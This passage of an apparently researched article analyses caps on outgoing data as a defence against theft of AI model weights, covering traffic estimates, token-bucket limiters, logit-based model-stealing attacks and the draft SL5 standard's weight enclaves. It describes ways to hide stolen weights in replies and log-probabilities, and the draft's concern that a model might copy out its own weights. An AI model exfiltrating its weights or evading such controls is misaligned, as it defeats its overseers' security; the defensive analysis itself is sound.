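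Some deployments send out far less. Pichai said more than 375 Google Cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous 12 months. A customer just above that threshold receives about 1 GB of text a day or less. If a provider ran a separate copy of a model for that customer, with its own capped link, stealing 3 TB through that link would take at least seven years.

Internal use can be small or very large, depending on who has access. Pichai said Google's own developers were processing more than 3 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. A model available only to Google's staff might therefore send out about 1 TB a day, more than OpenAI's total daily output in early 2024.

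Researchers at OpenAI each use about $600 of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. The article gives a market average price of 99 cents per million tokens, so $600 would buy about 600 million tokens. The model would write 30 to 60 million of those, or 120 to 240 MB of text a day for each researcher. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI may value its internal tokens differently.

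The table applies these figures to a 3 TB model. Each row assumes that the cap equals the average legitimate output and that an attacker uses all of it.

| Boundary drawn around | Text a day | Minimum transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| A deployment for one customer with a trillion tokens a year | 0.5–1.1 GB | 7–15 years |
| The single server from the earlier example, at full load | 7 GB | 14 months |
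| A model used by 1,000 researchers | 120–240 GB | 12–25 days |
| A model used by all of Google's developers | 0.6–1.2 TB | 2.5–5 days |
| One model with a quarter of the traffic, in one of ten Google data centers | 0.5–1.1 TB | 3–6 days |
| All models in one of ten Google data centers | 2.1–4.2 TB | 17–34 hours |
| One model with a quarter of the traffic, across Google | 5–11 TB | 7–14 hours |
| All of Google's products | 21–42 TB | 1.7–3.4 hours |

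The Google rows use the published figures for May. If all of Google's traffic has since grown as fast as its API traffic, the times are now about 40 percent shorter.

A 3 TB model may also be too large for one server, in which case several machines each hold part of it. An attacker who controls only one machine can't copy the other parts from its memory, but the boundary has to enclose the whole group.

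For its fourth security level, RAND gives an example limit on outgoing data of 5 percent of the weights' size per year, or about 410 MB a day for a 3 TB model. By the estimate above, two or three OpenAI researchers would use that up. A company could keep to this limit only if most of what the model writes, such as code and experiment results, stayed inside the boundary.

### Headroom for peaks

The cap in the table is too tight to use in practice. Demand varies during the day, so a provider whose link could carry only the average would have to turn users away at busy hours. The extra capacity a provider adds for those hours is called headroom, and a thief can use whatever part of it customers leave free.

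Suppose a data center sends out 3 TB a day, with traffic 50 percent above average for half the day and 50 percent below for the other half. A fixed cap high enough for the busy hours would let 4.5 TB leave each day. A thief could use the spare 1.5 TB a day to copy a 3 TB model in two days without delaying any answers.

The burst-tolerant limiter that Rinberg suggests is a token bucket, whose tokens are permissions to send data and have nothing to do with pieces of words. The bucket gains permissions at a fixed rate r, up to a maximum b, and each byte sent uses up one of them. When the bucket is empty, traffic has to wait for new permissions. The most that can leave in a time t is

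b + r × t

In the example, the provider could set r to 3.3 TB a day, 10 percent above average demand. During the busy half of the day, customers need 2.25 TB and the bucket gains 1.65 TB, so it must start with 0.6 TB. It refills during the quiet hours. A thief who wanted to avoid delaying customers could take only about 0.3 TB a day and would need ten days to copy the model instead of two.

The bucket adds much less protection against a thief who doesn't mind being noticed than against one who wants to stay hidden. The most data that could leave in any 24 hours falls from 4.5 TB to 3.9 TB, which is still more than the whole model.

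Headroom also has to cover growth. Google's API traffic rose 40 percent in the three months to October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). If a provider growing that fast adjusted its cap every three months, more than a quarter of the cap would be unused at the start of each period. More frequent adjustments would reduce the unused allowance but give more people regular access to the setting that protects the weights. A provider also needs spare capacity in case a site fails. If one of ten equally busy data centers goes down, the other nine each have to carry 11 percent more traffic.

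Unusual traffic within the headroom may be hard to recognize. Brown and colleagues point out that the load on inference servers varies so much that normal swings could conceal an attack, even though strange packets should be easy to spot because the servers do one predictable kind of work.

### Whether volume defeats the cap

Critics of upload limits argue that output has grown too large for the limits to work. Text is the only traffic a provider cannot switch off, they say, and a cap high enough to let all of it through would also let a model's weights through in a day or less. Figures for large public services support this argument. A 3 TB model with a quarter of Google's May traffic would send out 300 to 600 times its own size in six months, whereas Greenblatt expected a model's lifetime output to match the size of its weights. Even at about 1.4 bits per token, the best lossless compression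 Rinberg and colleagues measured on chat, the six-month output would be more than ten times the model's size.

Defenders reply that a thief can't use most of this traffic without visibly breaking the service. In the discussion of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, one reader argued that how much a thief can take depends on the headroom and on how long an obvious attack can run before someone stops it. Rinberg agreed that an attacker was unlikely to corrupt all the traffic.

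He still prefers to calculate with the full cap, because that result doesn't depend on guesses about detection. He estimates that a limiter should need fewer than 200 lines of code, or it could be a narrow cable. Either would be much easier for a security team to check than a system that looks for suspicious behavior.

Brown and colleagues calculated how much longer stealing a model could take if the defenders' argument holds. They assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which comes to 3 TB a day. They also assume that the attacker controls at most 0.2 percent of the accounts, since a larger share would look suspicious, and can hide data in at most a tenth of the bits in each reply, because the provider inspects outgoing traffic. The attacker could then extract at most 600 MB a day. At that rate, stealing their 3.6 TB model would take about 16 years, compared with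 29 hours if the attacker could use all the output.

Attackers can also shrink the weights before sending them, by a factor of 16 to 100 according to Brown and colleagues. Their model uses a factor of 32, which reduces the 16 years to about six months. If the provider has a 0.1 percent chance of discovering the theft on any given day, as they assume, the shorter time raises the attacker's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. They acknowledge that a fixed daily chance is unrealistic, because a more active attacker should be easier to catch.

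The result also depends on treating all users as equal. An attacker who controls the server has no reason to damage the answers of honest customers, who would receive useless data and complain. It makes more sense to send the weights to accounts that an accomplice controls. Honest customers would then see no broken answers, so the visible failures that the defenders describe would expose the attack only if the provider inspected the replies itself.

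A single business account can receive far more text than thousands of ordinary users. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about 1 trillion tokens a day. If 5 to 10 percent of those tokens are output, a company of that size receives 200 to 400 GB of text a day. An attacker who controlled both the servers and the company's account could steal a 3 TB model in 8 to 15 days at the customer's normal volume if nobody inspected the replies. If inspection forced the attacker to hide the data in a tenth of each reply, the theft would take 75 to 150 days. Even then, the account would carry at least 30 times as much stolen data as the 200,000 ordinary accounts that Brown and colleagues assume.

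## Log-probabilities, embeddings, images and audio: outputs larger than plain text

The estimates so far assume that a server sends out only text. Many services have also offered log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the output token and to the most likely alternatives. In early 2024, two groups of researchers found that log-probabilities could help ordinary customers work out facts that OpenAI and Google kept secret about their models.

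In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models. This layer is the table of weights that turns a model's internal calculations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. They also learned the width of five models, which is how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each position in a text. OpenAI had permitted the tests, and it confirmed all five widths.

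| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo that cost under $1,000. They measured a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty data could only raise the figure and designers usually choose powers of two. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number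 for each token.

The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta, the width is 8,192 and the vocabulary is 32,000 tokens, so the final layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent.

### Why logits reveal a model's width

To score the next token, a model of width h first computes h internal numbers, g₁ to g_h. It then multiplies them by the final layer, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns, w₁ to w_h. The complete list of logits, z, is

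z = g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + … + g_h w_h

The internal numbers change with every prompt, but the columns stay the same. If a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a width of one and a final layer of (2, 1, −1), its logits can be (4, 2, −2) or (−6, −3, 3), but never (1, 1, 1). All its possible logits lie on one line in three-dimensional space. With a width of two, they would lie on a plane.

A real model may have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but its logits vary in only h independent directions, where h is the model's width. Anyone with enough complete lists of logits can count these directions. Carlini and colleagues counted 2,047 on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts every value in a list by the same amount, so the directions can still be counted.

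The same directions reveal the final layer, but only up to an unknown mixing of its columns, because many combinations of final layer and internal numbers produce identical outputs. The method can't continue into earlier layers, which contain nonlinear steps. The researchers' blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that extending the method directly to the whole model is probably impossible.

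No commercial API known to the researchers returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also offered logit bias, a setting that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block unwanted words. The researchers combined the two features to reconstruct the missing values.

### What the companies changed

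The researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the blog post, both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

One OpenAI customer wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the company's forum, that `logit_bias` still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned. Another reported in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* that the API now returned the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. OpenAI had made the leak harder to exploit while allowing a larger output.

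The attack was still possible after the change. Carlini and colleagues found that they could recover logits using logit bias alone, at about ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing logit bias would prevent the attack, but customers who used it to control the model's text would lose that ability.

By November 2026, many of the newest models returned no log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists them as unsupported on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probabilities field from any request that uses reasoning. Within the GPT-6 family, developers can switch reasoning off only on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so only requests to those two models can include the field.

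Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025. A year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. In Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's API, the log-probability field is always empty, according to the company's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

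Security may not be the reason. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. A developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* points out that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked the logprobs field since the first one, o1-preview.

Models that still return log-probabilities can leak smaller facts even without logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format of a model's logits from 20 values returned by a single request. They found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use BF16, a two-byte format, while Gemini 2.0 uses a four-byte one. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top 20 logits can also reveal details of an input that the user's question was not about. This puts the privacy of inputs at risk but does not expose the weights.

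### Leaking facts and making room for theft

All these leaks came from servers working as intended. An output cap does little against leaks this small, especially as customers can collect the data slowly. The remedy is to change what customers can ask for. Finlayson and colleagues considered the harm small, since knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences, but worried that later attacks might recover more.

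Log-probabilities cause a different problem if a thief controls the server, because they increase how much stolen weight data the outputs can carry. Removing log-probabilities would reduce that amount, but removing logit bias would not, because logit bias is an input that customers send.

Log-probabilities are also a good place to hide data. If the server sends each one as a four-byte number, a thief can overwrite the last byte and change the value by at most about one part in 30,000. With 20 values per token, the thief can hide 20 bytes, five times the size of the token. Customers would have trouble noticing. Finlayson and colleagues found that OpenAI's API gave slightly different values when they repeated a request, perhaps because it ran on different hardware.

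### Bytes per unit of output

The table compares the sizes of different outputs. The values in the arithmetic column are typical or illustrative, and protocol overhead would add to all of them.

| Output | Arithmetic | Size | Equivalent in text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text token | about three-quarters of a word | 4 bytes | 1 |
| Top-20 log-probabilities for one token | 20 × (4-byte token number + 4-byte value) | 160 bytes | 40 |
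| Full logits for one token | 128,000 values × 2 bytes | 256 kB | 64,000 |
| One embedding | 3,072 values × 4 bytes | 12 kB | 3,100 |
| One second of speech, as text | 2.5 words × 6 characters | 15 bytes | 4 |
| One second of speech, uncompressed | 24,000 samples × 2 bytes | 48 kB | 12,000 |
| One second of speech, compressed | 24,000 bits ÷ 8 | 3 kB | 750 |
| One image, uncompressed | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels × 3 bytes | 3.1 MB | 790,000 |
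| One image, compressed | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels × 2 bits ÷ 8 | 262 kB | 66,000 |
| 20 seconds of video, uncompressed | 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes × 24 frames × 20 s | 3 GB | 750 million |
| 20 seconds of video, compressed | 8 million bits ÷ 8 × 20 s | 20 MB | 5 million |

The 20-second video matches a real product, OpenAI's Sora video service. In March 2026, OpenAI extended the service's maximum clip length to 20 seconds and added output at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels for the larger of its two Sora models.

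If the single server from the earlier example sends only text, a thief needs 14 months to move a 3 TB model. If it sends the top 20 log-probabilities with every token, its cap has to rise from 80 kB to 3.3 MB per second, and the theft takes 11 days. With full logits, it takes ten minutes. If only one token in a hundred carries log-probabilities and the cap is set to match that use, the theft still takes about ten months.

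RAND's suggestion for its third security level permits logits as well as tokens, but a rate limit would have to distinguish the two. RAND's example for the fourth level allows a 3 TB model to output 410 MB a day. That is enough for 100 million text tokens, but only 1,600 full lists of logits, 1,600 compressed images or 20 short videos.

### Dropping or rounding a field

If a provider stops returning log-probabilities, its output falls back to about 4 bytes per token. Customers then can't see how confident the model was in each word or which alternatives it considered. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) promoted log-probabilities as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread about GPT-5 asked for another way to score confidence.

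Customers also lose a way to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a model's set of possible outputs works like a signature. If the logits change but the set stays the same, the provider may have edited a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the set changes too, the provider has probably altered the final layer or switched to another model.

Some applications need only the probability of the chosen token. Rounded to a whole percentage, it has 101 possible values and fits in one byte, so the server's output grows from 4 bytes per token to 5. This cuts the minimum time to transfer the 3 TB model from 14 months to 11. Customers keep a rough confidence score but lose the alternative tokens and the finer differences between probabilities.

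A provider can also shrink the top 20 log-probabilities without losing information. In a model whose logits are in BF16, each log-probability is a two-byte logit minus a constant that all 20 share. The server can send the 20 logits and the constant in 44 bytes, and a machine outside the boundary can do the subtraction. The token numbers need another 43 bytes, because 17 bits are enough to identify one of 128,000 tokens. The total is 87 bytes instead of 160.

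If a customer wants the probabilities only to choose between categories, the server can choose and send out a label instead. OpenAI's Decisions API, released in October 2026, returns structured answers to as many as 400 questions per request. If every answer were yes or no, all 400 would fit in 50 bytes, but the customer would not receive a written explanation.

Encrypted fields are harder to shrink. OpenAI says that for customers who do not let it store their conversations, the GPT-5.6 API returns encrypted records of the model's reasoning, which the customer sends back with the next request. A record holding 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take up about 40 kB, or 53 kB once encoded as ordinary characters, while a visible answer of 500 tokens would take up only 2 kB. An inspector without the key also can't distinguish encrypted reasoning from encrypted weights.

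The provider could store the reasoning inside the boundary and return a short reference number. Customers would then have to let the provider store that part of their conversations. The provider could instead delete the reasoning after each answer, but the model would then have to redo some of it.

### Using smaller models for rich outputs

A company can serve rich outputs from models whose loss would do less harm. Embeddings are a simple case. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can find other passages on the same subject. A small model outside the boundary can compute embeddings directly from the customer's text, without using the protected model. Customers give up whatever finer distinctions the larger model could have made.

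A spoken conversation requires more coordination between models. OpenAI offers a voice model, GPT-Live-1, that keeps a conversation going while a backend model handles reasoning and tools. OpenAI presents this as a product feature, but it would also suit an output cap. A protected backend model can send 15 bytes of text for each second of speech, which the voice model outside can turn into 48 kB of audio.

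The voice model might misstate the answer, and users may have to wait while the two models exchange messages. Text also leaves out tone and emphasis, unless the backend adds instructions on how to speak. Incoming data has no cap, so the protected model can still receive the user's original recording, including how the user sounds.

For an image, the protected model can write a detailed description and leave the drawing to a smaller model. A 500-token description takes up 2 kB, compared with 262 kB for a compressed picture. The user loses any detail that the description omits or the smaller model draws badly. Office documents lose less detail, because a program can build them exactly from written instructions. OpenAI already provides separate computing environments with software for creating spreadsheets, presentations and Word files.

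This approach doesn't help if the company wants to protect the image, voice or video model itself, because a thief could copy the model's weights over the larger link its output requires.

### Running the decoder outside the boundary

Many image and audio models first generate a compact code and then run a decoder, a smaller network that turns the code into pixels or sound. A provider can keep the generator inside the boundary, send out the code and run the decoder outside.

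Suppose a speech model represents each second of sound as 75 groups of eight codes, and each code has 1,024 possible values. Each code takes 10 bits, so one second takes 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. That is 64 times smaller than uncompressed sound and four times smaller than the compressed speech in the table, but 50 times larger than the text.

The saving can be much greater for images. If a model represents a picture as a grid of 32 × 32 codes, each with 16,384 possible values, the picture takes up 1.8 kB. The decoder may turn this into 3.1 MB of pixels, but the pixels contain no more information from inside the boundary than the codes did. If a service sends out ten million images a day and nothing else, a thief using the whole link would need 27 hours to steal a 3 TB model through compressed images, but more than five months through the codes.

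This approach is pointless for some models because their internal codes are too large. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, often work with a grid of continuous numbers. A grid of 128 × 128 positions with 16 two-byte numbers at each takes up 524 kB, twice the size of the compressed picture. Unless the provider can round the numbers heavily without spoiling the result, it would do better to decode the image inside and compress it in the usual way. Video codes can be larger still. With the same spatial compression and one grid for every four frames, the 20-second clip would need about 124 MB, versus 20 MB as ordinary compressed video.

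The decoder's weights are then outside, where a thief can copy them more easily, but they are usually a small part of the system and can't create a new picture from a prompt on their own. The provider also has to update the decoder together with the model that produces its codes, because a decoder trained for one set of codes won't decode another correctly.

Users mostly lose fine detail. A code of 1.8 kB cannot preserve every small letter, face or texture in a large picture, so the decoder invents plausible detail to fill the gaps. This may not matter for an illustration, but an edited photograph could come back with changes the user never requested.

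Diagrams and logos can avoid this loss. In November 2026, OpenAI added SVG output to its image models. An SVG file can describe a picture as text by listing shapes, positions and colors, which the user's browser then draws. A simple diagram may need only a few kilobytes and stays sharp at any size, but the format works poorly for photographs.

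## The draft SL5 standard: weights in an enclave, tools and orchestration outside

The choice of which machines to put inside a boundary affects how much data must cross it. A draft security standard from March 2026 puts only the systems that need a model's weights inside a capped zone, called a Weight Enclave. This arrangement suits AI agents, programs in which a model uses software tools to work through a task, because an agent usually reads far more than it writes.

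### A standard for companies whose models do research

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. The task force is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, and brings together AI companies, data center operators, chip providers and government representatives, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

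*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. These experts know things years ahead of published research and can use a state's existing infrastructure and access. The draft also treats the model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out. The draft has no measures specific to that threat, but its defenses against states largely cover it.

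The draft is mainly intended for an AI company that has almost fully automated its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of such a company's models to come increasingly from this internal work, more than from serving customers. The draft therefore prohibits any connection between the SL5 network and outside networks, which rules out a public API. Ten months earlier, in the talk Thiergart (2025), *Security*, the lead author listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open question. The draft allows inference, but only for the company's own staff and systems.

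Version 0.1 is a partial standard. It covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and its authors expect to revise it significantly. It is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from the same catalog for a lower level, meant to stop organized criminals and insiders. RAND expects companies to need six to 12 months to introduce them.

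### The limit on outgoing data

NIST's control SC-7(10) requires an organization to prevent information from being smuggled out and to test its defenses. For Weight Enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing bandwidth. Companies would also monitor traffic and look for hidden data, but the limit has to hold even if nobody notices the theft.

The control requires the protected models to be "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary." A company that can't meet this condition needs a different defense. By the earlier estimates, a public service on the scale of Google's would fail within hours or days, while a model that a small research team uses might pass.

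The draft doesn't say how much larger the models must be. It tells companies to set the limit according to the size of the model and the threat they face, so that theft would take unacceptably long, and lists the bandwidth thresholds among its open questions. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow SC-7(10) with limits a thousand times apart. RAND's example for its fourth level, 5 percent of the weights' size per year, is more concrete, although RAND meant it for weaker attackers.

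To stay under a low limit, a company can move systems that exchange large amounts of data with the model into the enclave. For example, a trillion tokens of training data that a model writes for its successor would take up 4 TB. None of that has to cross the boundary if the successor trains in the same enclave.

A company can also process the model's output before it leaves the enclave. The draft suggests combining results, extracting only the necessary information and removing reasoning text. Removing the reasoning can greatly reduce the amount of output. In *SHERLOC* (2026), an agent that searches for the source of software faults used an average of 19,500 tokens on reasoning, compared with 9,000 tokens of tool results. Many providers already hide reasoning from users, but if it never leaves the enclave, any system that checks it for signs of misbehavior would have to run inside too.

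### What belongs inside an enclave

A second control, SC-7(21), separates systems by whether they need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), inference and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations) all need it, so they run inside an enclave. Everything else runs in the wider SL5 network, including models whose theft would do less harm.

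Another control, CM-7(5), allows an enclave to run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. It bans interactive coding environments, so a researcher can't type code and run it next to the weights. Programs that a model writes for its research experiments must also run outside the enclave, on isolated machines with few privileges.

This rule uses up some of the output budget, because every program the model writes has to leave the enclave before it can run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model could instead send a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out. If the plan takes 500 tokens and the finished program 10,000, sending the plan cuts the outgoing text by 95 percent. The weaker model may make mistakes, but the limit does not apply to incoming text, so the protected model can read the whole program and send back corrections.

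Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly over a network. If it needs to send more data out of an enclave than the limit allows, it has to carry the data on encrypted drives. The draft leaves open whether an enclave needs its own building or could be a separate room or rack.

Anything that leaves an enclave arrives in the wider SL5 network, which is cut off from the outside, so a thief has to cross two boundaries. The wider network is probably easier to attack because more people use it and it runs code that has been checked less thoroughly. It may extend to offices in other cities over encrypted links. In her talk, Thiergart had warned that leading engineers would not move to the desert to work beside a data center. Under the draft they wouldn't have to, but their offices would need shielded walls and guarded entrances,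 and would have to be windowless where safety rules permit.

### Following an agent through one task

Besides the model, a typical agent service has an orchestrator, also called a harness. This program sends the model instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and records the work. The service may also have a search engine, a document store and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). None of these needs the weights, so SC-7(21) places them outside the enclave.

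Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a data-processing program keeps crashing. The work takes five calls to the model:

1. The orchestrator sends in the question, along with general instructions and descriptions of the tools, for a total of 10,000 tokens. The model replies with a search query of 50 tokens.
2. The search engine finds several documents, and the orchestrator sends in 2,000 tokens of results. The model asks for one of the documents, using another 50 tokens.
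3. The document store supplies the text, which is 8,000 tokens long. The model writes a test program of 500 tokens.
4. The sandbox runs the program and produces 1,500 tokens of output. The model writes a correction of 300 tokens.
5. The sandbox runs the full set of tests and produces 21,500 tokens of output. The model writes a 600-token report for the researcher.

The sandbox figures are in line with measurements in *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of coding agents. It reports 1,497 tokens of command output for GPT-5 mini on one benchmark and 21,460 on another, where Java and TypeScript projects produced long error messages. The agents wrote only a few hundred tokens to create a file.

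The table converts the example to bytes at 4 bytes per token, leaving out reasoning and protocol overhead. It shows both the new text and the full record, which the orchestrator resends with every call.

| Call | New text going in | Full record going in | Text coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question; search query | 40 kB | 40.0 kB | 0.2 kB |
| 2. Search results; document request | 8 kB | 48.2 kB | 0.2 kB |
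| 3. Document; test program | 32 kB | 80.4 kB | 2.0 kB |
| 4. First test output; correction | 6 kB | 88.4 kB | 1.2 kB |
| 5. Full test output; report | 86 kB | 175.6 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Total | 172 kB | 432.6 kB | 6.0 kB |

About 70 times as much text enters the enclave as leaves it. If the model also wrote 19,500 tokens of reasoning, as in *SHERLOC*, and that reasoning left the enclave too, the outgoing total would rise from 6 kB to 84 kB.

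RAND's example limit, 410 MB a day for a 3 TB model, would allow 68,000 tasks like this one a day, or 4,900 if the reasoning also leaves the enclave. Real tasks are often longer. Most of the models in *Coherence Collapse* made 20 to 40 tool calls per run. If each call took 300 tokens, the same limit would allow 8,500 to 17,000 runs a day.

Demand would also be hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured the token use of agents on real software problems. According to the summary in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), these tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, most of them input, and token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs of the same task. A company would need spare capacity or a queue for the longest runs.

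The ratio is less favorable when several agents work together. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* also cites a study of ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles develop software by talking to each other. In that study, input made up only 53.9 percent of the tokens. If an orchestrator outside the enclave passes messages between agents, every message must leave and re-enter the enclave. A relay inside would avoid this, but the company would have to test and sign it like any other enclave software.

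### Why the tools stay outside

Tool results mostly flow into the enclave because the model needs them to decide what to do next, but the tools may produce far more data than the model reads. Suppose the program in the example creates a 500 MB file that the researcher wants to keep. If the sandbox is outside the enclave, the file never crosses the boundary, whereas if it runs on the host that holds the weights, sending the file out uses more than a day's allowance under RAND's limit.

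Running tools on the host would also put unreviewed code next to the weights. The model might write harmful code by mistake or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. If that code broke out of its sandbox, it could read the weights from memory. The tools would need network access to fetch documents or install software, and each connection would give an attacker another way to send data out.

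The orchestrator runs less dangerous code than the sandbox, but keeping it outside the enclave too makes it easier to update. Anthropic's engineers write in *Scaling Managed Agents* that a harness reflects assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and that these become outdated as models improve. They had added a feature to their harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit. If the harness ran inside an enclave, the company would have to test and sign every such change.

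Commercial agent platforms already separate some of these parts. OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop* describes how the command-line program for Codex, the company's coding agent, sends requests to the model over HTTP, so the model's servers don't have to run the agent's tools. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the harness and the sandbox also run separately. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, when both ran in one container, the code ran close to the customer's credentials, and the whole run was lost if the container failed.

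In the newer design, a log of every model call, tool call and result connects the two parts. *Ingest*, a set of notes on Anthropic's design, describes a very simple interface between them, in which the harness sends a tool's name and input and gets text back. Anthropic's separation protects credentials and makes failures easier to recover from, but it doesn't limit what the model's own servers can send out. The design is evidence that agents can work through a narrow text interface, which an enclave also needs.

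### Delay and repeated context

Separating the parts can make an agent faster. *Anthropic Managed Agents*, another secondary account, reports that after Anthropic split the harness from the sandbox, the median delay fell by 60 percent and the delay in the slowest cases fell by more than 90 percent. Claude could now begin work without waiting for a container to start.

An enclave boundary also adds some delay. If each round trip across it takes 50 milliseconds, the five calls in the example add a quarter of a second. OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user request. With 300 calls, the extra delay would be 15 seconds, which is small for a task that takes many minutes.

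The output cap could cause longer waits. An allowance of 410 MB a day is about 4.7 kB a second, so the 2.4 kB report takes half a second to send even on an idle link. If 100 agents finish similar reports at the same moment, the last one waits about 50 seconds. A token bucket would shorten these waits.

Resending the full record makes incoming traffic grow much faster than outgoing traffic. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) gives formulas for both. If q is the original task, aₜ is what the model writes at step t and oₜ is the result the tool returns, then over T steps

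incoming text = Σ (q + a₁ + o₁ + … + aₜ₋₁ + oₜ₋₁)

outgoing text = Σ aₜ

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. If the steps are of similar size, doubling their number doubles the outgoing text. In a long run, it roughly quadruples the incoming text. InfoQ (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of this growth as "quadratic" in the amount of data sent to the model.

OpenAI's remedy is prompt caching, in which the server reuses the KV cache for the unchanged part of the prompt. The cache can stay inside the enclave. Caching saves computing time, but the orchestrator may still resend all the text.

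Incoming text also uses a little of the output budget. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, the receiving machine sends confirmations that data has arrived. If it sends one 40-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,460 bytes, receiving the 433 kB in the example generates about 6 kB of outgoing traffic, as much as all the text the model wrote.

Keeping the record inside the enclave would reduce the incoming text to 172 kB and the confirmations to about 2.4 kB. It would also let the model keep its earlier reasoning between calls without sending it out of the enclave. But the enclave would need storage and software to manage the record, and the draft calls for as little software there as possible.

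Shortening tool results is a less reliable way to save. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool results. The cost rose by 6.8 percent, and the agent had to take extra steps to recover the missing information. With an output cap, each extra step would also require another outgoing message, so the company may do better to let the model read the full result the first time.

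### Training across several sites

The one-facility rule could prevent a company from training a protected model across several data centers. Ordinary distributed training requires the sites to exchange updates called gradients, which can be as large as the model. At RAND's 5 percent limit, sending out one 3 TB update would take 20 years, and a training run may need many thousands of updates.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under their rules. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day. The suggestion is for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. Each site could train alone for a day and then combine its results with those of the other sites, though the sites' copies of the model would diverge during that day.

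The rule might change if long-distance links turn out to be safe enough. The draft requires at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every connection between SL5 facilities, but leaves open whether even that would stop a leading state. If a company could trust the encryption, it could in principle treat two sites as one enclave and apply a single output cap to both. Otherwise, a company whose next model needs more power than one site can supply would have to choose between following the draft standard and doing the larger training run.

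### Researchers' access to model internals

Researchers who study a protected model would also find the enclave restrictive. Thiergart argued in her talk that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The draft allows rapid experiments in the wider SL5 network, but the enclave's strict rules apply to research on the weights themselves. Researchers can't try out code interactively there, and two people must approve privileged operations on the weights, at least one of whom must hold the highest internal clearance.

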